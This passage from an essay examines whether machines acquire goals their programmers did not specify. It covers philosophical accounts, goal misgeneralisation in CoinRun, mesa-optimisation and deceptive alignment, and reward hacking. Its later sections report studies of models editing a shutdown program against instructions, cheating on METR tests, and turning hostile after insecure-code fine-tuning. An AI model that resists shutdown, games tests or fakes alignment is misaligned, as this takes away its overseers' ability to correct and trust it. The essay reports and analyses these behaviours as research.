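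Very simple machines can meet this standard. Harvey's *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational* describes a toy vehicle with two light sensors, each wired to the motor on the opposite side. Light on the left speeds up the right wheel, so the vehicle turns towards a lamp and follows it when it moves. But feedback does not account for every case. Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) mentions a salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched after that stream has dried up. The salmon still seems to have a goal, although it can't be getting any signals from the stream.

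The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a second account, on which people are justified in attributing goals to a system if this helps to predict its behaviour. According to Okasha, Dennett saw no sharp line between really having a goal and behaving as if one had it. Assuming that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees predicts its behaviour, but the rule "on below 20, off above" does too, so the assumption adds almost nothing. Reading the self-copying program's instructions predicts its behaviour better than attributing a goal to it. The maze agent has too many parameters to read this way, but assuming that it is heading for the exit may predict its path through mazes it has never seen.

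Such predictions can fail when circumstances change. Okasha gives the example of Portia spiders, which make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, as if they had planned the route. Experiments showed that the spider picks its direction from moment to moment by a simple rule about the horizontal lines it sees. Someone who assumed a plan would predict the detours correctly in the wild, but probably not in a laboratory where the lines led elsewhere.

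Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that a system's goals depend on its history of learning or selection. Such a history can also produce functions without goals. The heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts persisted by doing so, but it has no goals. Butlin thinks AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also has a function but no goals. Its training compared each answer with the right label, and its answers did not affect which picture came next. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, strengthens actions that lead to reward many steps later. Butlin thinks a system has a goal only if it learned its behaviour through a process sensitive to such later effects.

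On this account, the maze agent has a goal and the thermostat does not, because the thermostat never learned anything. The copying loop in a soup has a function, since it spread by copying, but it has no goal because the program does not learn from the results of its actions. A language model that has only been through pretraining has no goals either, because its outputs during training did not affect its later inputs. Butlin also accepts that two networks could behave identically while only one is an agent, if one learned from rewards and the other learned to imitate it. This is a strange result if the aim is to predict what a machine will do next, but Butlin is asking which standard makes an action a success or a failure.

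The fourth account ties goals to self-maintenance. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in 2022 that organisms have goals of their own because they continually build and repair themselves. Food matters to a bacterium because without it the bacterium falls apart. Harvey similarly holds that words such as "goal" and "desire" suit living creatures whose primary goal is survival, though he would cautiously extend them to some artificial ones. The thermostat and the maze agent have no goals of their own on this account, because they go on existing whether they succeed or not. The self-copying program comes closer, since its lineage disappears if it stops copying, but it does not build the computer that runs it.

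| Account | Thermostat | Self-copying program | Maze agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Goal | No goal | Goal, if it corrects its course |
| Usefulness in prediction | Hardly | No goal | Goal, if it copes with new mazes |
| History of learning or selection | No goal | Function only | Goal |
| Self-maintenance | No goal | Partly, at most | No goal |

The prediction account is the most useful of the four for anticipating a machine's behaviour. It is also the easiest to test, by moving the shelf or the exit and seeing where the machine goes.

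### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. They calculate how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Real agents make mistakes, so the assumption has to allow for different levels of competence. If U is the value of the outcome, the predicted probability of action a in situation s is

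π_β(a | s) = exp(β × E[U | a, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | a′, s]),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. With β = 0, every action is equally likely, and with a very large β, the agent almost always takes the best one. For a single choice between n actions, the measure is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)],

where E averages over what the agent actually does. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

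In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that always turns left scores 0, because it finds the cheese only half the time. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues count consistent avoidance as goal-directed, but note that one could make its score negative.

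The score depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any agent that behaves predictably gets the maximum score if the "outcome" is its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure how strongly a language model aims to produce the text it writes. The measure also covers only situations where the researcher observed the agent. If the cheese always lies under a lamp, a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks light get the same scores for both goals.

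### Goals that score equally well in training

Training has the same limitation. Suppose an agent practises on 1,000 levels of a game, each with a coin worth 10 points at its right-hand end. A policy of going to the coin earns 10 points per level, but so does a policy of going as far right as possible, or of looking for the wall behind the coin. Because all three earn the same reward, the learner's inductive bias and chance determine which one it learns.

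Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when policies that behave alike in training behave differently in new situations. In goal misgeneralisation, a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the outcome its reward function rewards, so it scores badly. This differs from reward hacking, in which the agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted.

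Langosco and colleagues say this can happen only under two conditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work elsewhere, and some other outcome must accompany the rewarded one during training but not afterwards. They expect an agent to learn to pursue the other outcome if it is easier to recognise or gives more frequent signs of progress. The agent can move right at every step, for example, but it reaches a coin only once per level.

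### Agents that ran past the coin

The main experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

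The coin did have some influence, since the trained agents missed it less often than the team calculated they would if it were invisible. Changing the training levels had a much larger effect. When the team put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of them, agents became much better at going to the coin wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could later find them anywhere. The reward function was the same throughout, so the learned goal depended on where somebody had placed the coins.

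The CoinRun agent consists of a policy and a critic, which estimates the agent's future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall that ends the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The team then made the wall permeable to test whether the policy was also aiming for it. The agent went straight through all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall. So the policy had learned to go right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

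The maze experiment is better evidence of a goal than the game in which the agent ran right. The way forward in that game is nearly always to the right, so running right could be little more than a habit. In the maze experiment, the team trained an agent in mazes with cheese in the upper right-hand corner and then moved the cheese. The agent ignored the cheese and found its way to the corner. Every maze was different, so the agent had to take a different series of turns each time to reach the same place, which is what goal-directed behaviour requires.

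In another game, the agent got a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the team reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them could no longer help it get a reward. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

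Langosco and colleagues also tried to distinguish goals from habits by calculating whether an agent's path through a small grid was better explained by its heading for some square or by its following fixed responses. For an agent that went to the goal's old position, they calculated a 99.99 per cent probability that it was heading for a square. For one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was 7 per cent. The method needs a list of every possible goal, so it quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

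These experiments count against claim 3, that the criterion must state the goal the system ends up pursuing. Langosco and colleagues' reward for the coin was correct, unlike the formula in Wiener's bottle factory, but the agent learned a different goal.

More varied training is an obvious remedy, and moving a coin is easy, but a designer first has to notice which things always occur together. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another approach, in which an agent kept learning on levels where the coin was elsewhere. It received no reward information on those levels, but reportedly came to pursue the coin.

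### Evolution and the aims of animals

Natural selection is the oldest example of a process that produces goals that nobody specified. Since the late 1950s, biologists have used "teleonomy" for the purposiveness of organisms, to distinguish it from the discredited idea that evolution itself follows a plan. Okasha explains that organisms can have goals even though evolution has none. Animals look for food and mates, and at least some probably do so because they represent what they want.

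An animal's goal can also differ from the function of its behaviour. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day to keep the light around them roughly constant. The philosopher Larry Wright called constant light the goal of this behaviour and a constant oxygen supply its function. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that the two can differ. The plankton respond to light because it used to coincide with something that affected their survival, much as the right-hand end of a level coincided with the coin.

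People, the most familiar case, care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have, and many use birth control. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, an online companion to a book warning about advanced AI, argues that machines will also develop priorities nobody specified. Ancestors who persistently pursued hot meals and sharper axes had more children, so people came to want these things and did not develop a single overriding desire for descendants. By analogy, training on difficult tasks should produce machines that are persistent, but not necessarily in pursuing what their developers intended.

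The analogy shows that selection can produce aims that are not part of the selection criterion, but it is weak evidence about how often training will do so. A developer can anticipate a problem and change the training conditions, for example by moving the coin in 2 per cent of the levels, whereas natural selection could not adjust in advance for birth control. Developers can also test a model before releasing it, though this helps only if the possible goals they have in mind would lead to different behaviour in the tests.

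Biology also shows that a body can act for more than one purpose. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, which is what the parasite needs. Okasha concludes that treating an organism as an agent with a goal makes sense only if its traits mostly work towards the same end. A trained network may also lack this unity. In CoinRun, a researcher who looked only at the critic would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

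### Optimisers inside trained networks

The maze agent might have reached the corner by following learned responses to each junction, or by comparing possible routes and choosing one. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is about the second possibility. Training is a search through possible networks, and the paper points out that it may find a network that does its own search. Such a network would compare options by an internal standard, which the paper calls its mesa-objective. For example, if every exit in training had a green door, a network could choose routes by how quickly they lead to a green door, and this would work perfectly until the exit doors changed color.

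Hubinger and colleagues also described a more worrying case, in which a network understands that it is in training and has an objective that extends beyond the training period. Such a network could behave as its developers want so that training does not change that objective. Its good results would then not be evidence that it had learned the right goal.

Langosco and colleagues stress that their agents do not show learned optimisation, since an agent can pursue the wrong outcome without any internal search. Other work offers some evidence of learned planning. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues reported that an agent trained on Sokoban formed internal plans for moving the boxes, although nobody had built a planning procedure into it. When they edited these plans, the agent's behaviour changed to match. The plans served the goal of the puzzle, so the experiment supports the idea that training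 can produce a planner, but not that the planner will have a different objective from the one it was trained on.

### Reward as a cause, not an aim

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. He disputed the assumption, common in discussions of reinforcement learning, that a trained agent wants reward. Minsky's animal, which would keep turning right if the Trainer left, is a simple example. It turns right because reward changed it, but it doesn't follow that it turns right to get more reward.

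Turner's argument explains why a CoinRun agent can keep running to the right without any reward for it, but it does not show that an agent will never want reward. If thinking about how the scorer works leads to higher scores, training will strengthen that kind of thinking too. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately produced a model that thinks this way. They trained it on invented documents that listed odd preferences of reward models, such as for chocolate in recipes, and then rewarded it for satisfying some of them. The model also satisfied preferences from the documents that it had not been rewarded for satisfying. A goal of pleasing the reward model predicted its behaviour better than a list of separate habits did.

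Turner and Butlin can both be right. Training selected the CoinRun agent's actions for their contribution to reward, so by Butlin's standard the agent seems to be failing when it runs past the coin. Turner asks what the agent is organised around, and by that standard it is succeeding at something else.

### Goals or habits in language models

Psychologists can test whether an animal is acting on a goal or out of habit. After a rat learns to press a lever for food, the experimenter makes the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, Anthony Dickinson regards the behaviour as a habit, because it no longer depends on whether the rat wants the food. To count behaviour as goal-directed, he also requires the animal to learn when a different action starts to produce the food, which Okasha considers too strict. Researchers can test language models in a similar way by changing the reason for an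 action and seeing whether the model still does it.

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models altered the shutdown program so that they could continue. In certain versions of the test, one did so in up to 97 per cent of runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions had a large effect, so what looks like a goal of staying switched on may not be one. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had examined an earlier version of the test and found that the behaviour disappeared in the models they tested once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems.

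A model with a strong aim of surviving should resist shutdown no matter which task has priority. A tendency to finish the assigned task explains the results better. This tendency may still be more than a habit, because to finish the task the models edited a program that was not part of the mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests is similar, because the model found different exploits in different tasks. In both cases, the models found their own ways to reach a result that their training had probably rewarded, and ignored what the people in charge wanted.

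Other learned behaviour looks less like a goal. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, for instance by saying that AI should enslave people. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The model had evidently learned something broader than how to write bad code, and what it learned depended on the apparent reason for writing it. But it answered normally about 80 per cent of the time, which fits better with the idea that it sometimes played a malicious character than with a stable aim of harming people.

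The objection that apparent goals are only shallow habits is right about some cases, so each one has to be tested. For example, a model trained on many stories about machines resisting shutdown can resist shutdown itself without having a motive to do so. Okasha doubts that anyone will find exact behavioural criteria that settle such questions for animals, and there is no reason to expect this to be easier for language models.

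### Samuel's argument, step by step

Claim 4 holds that whatever goals a machine has are its programmers' goals, or follow from them. Samuel's case for it comes down to this:

1. Every step the machine takes follows the programmer's rules.
2. Whatever follows from the rules was put in by the programmer.
3. So the machine's goals are the programmer's goals.

The first step is nearly true. A learning program also depends on data and random numbers that the programmer doesn't have to know, although she wrote the rules for using them. A language model's data include the aims of many other people.

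The problem is that "put in" can mean either that the programmer caused something or that she specified it. The second step is true if it means "caused", because without her rules the agent would not run to the right. But the conclusion requires "specified", and the CoinRun team did not specify running to the right. A person who writes a program to calculate pi causes the millionth digit to appear without having chosen it. Similarly, a programmer can cause a goal that she has never thought of, does not share and would have removed if she had noticed it.

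Samuel argued that goals the programmer did not write down are subsidiary to the ones she did. This fails in the keys and chests example. While keys were scarce, collecting them served the goal of opening chests. Once keys were plentiful, the agent kept collecting them at the expense of opening chests, so collecting keys was no longer subsidiary to anything the team wanted.

Something can also produce goals without having them itself. If goals always belonged to whatever produced them, an animal's goals would be evolution's goals, but evolution has none. Samuel might reply that a programmer, unlike evolution, has purposes, but that shows only that a machine's goals could match its maker's. His argument does still hold for responsibility. Whoever chose the levels can be blamed for an agent that ignores the coin, just as the factory owner can be blamed for the bottles.

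A defender of claim 4 could instead appeal to Butlin and say that the agent's goal is still the reward, which the programmer wrote, and that the agent pursues it badly. That description is sensible for judging whether the agent has done its job, but it doesn't help predict what the agent will do, because an agent that was trying and failing to reach the coin would not end up somewhere else so reliably.

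### Whether a machine needs something at stake

The best reply on Samuel's behalf comes from the self-maintenance account. On this view, "running to the right" is only our description of what the agent does. Nothing is good or bad for the agent, so the only real goals in the laboratory are those of the people there, and the agent is a tool that does not work properly. Jaeger and his colleagues add that an organism can discover new uses for the things around it because they are relevant to its needs, while a program works within possibilities someone has laid out for it.

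This reply gives claim 4 less support than it seems to. If machines have no goals, then it is trivially true that all their goals are their programmers', because there are no goals that could be exceptions. Samuel's conclusion was meant to reassure people that a machine's apparent intentions come from human ones, but an agent that skilfully heads for the wrong corner is just as much of a problem even if nothing is at stake for it.

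The self-maintenance requirement is also open to dispute. People sometimes give their lives for a cause, which is clearly a real goal even though pursuing it kills them. Defenders can answer that only a creature that maintains itself could have come to care about a cause. But that makes self-maintenance part of how goals arise, and it is then unclear why another process, such as training, could not also produce them.

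The account does not permanently exclude machines. Harvey argues that evolution shows how wants can arise from facts about which creatures survive, without a designer to supply them. A robot that had to find its own energy and replace its own worn parts would have something at stake in the relevant sense, even if people had built the first one. No experiment described so far has produced a system with both something at stake and the ability to try another approach. The programs in the soups lack the second, since they cannot do anything else when copying fails. Trained agents can change their route, but they lose nothing by giving up.
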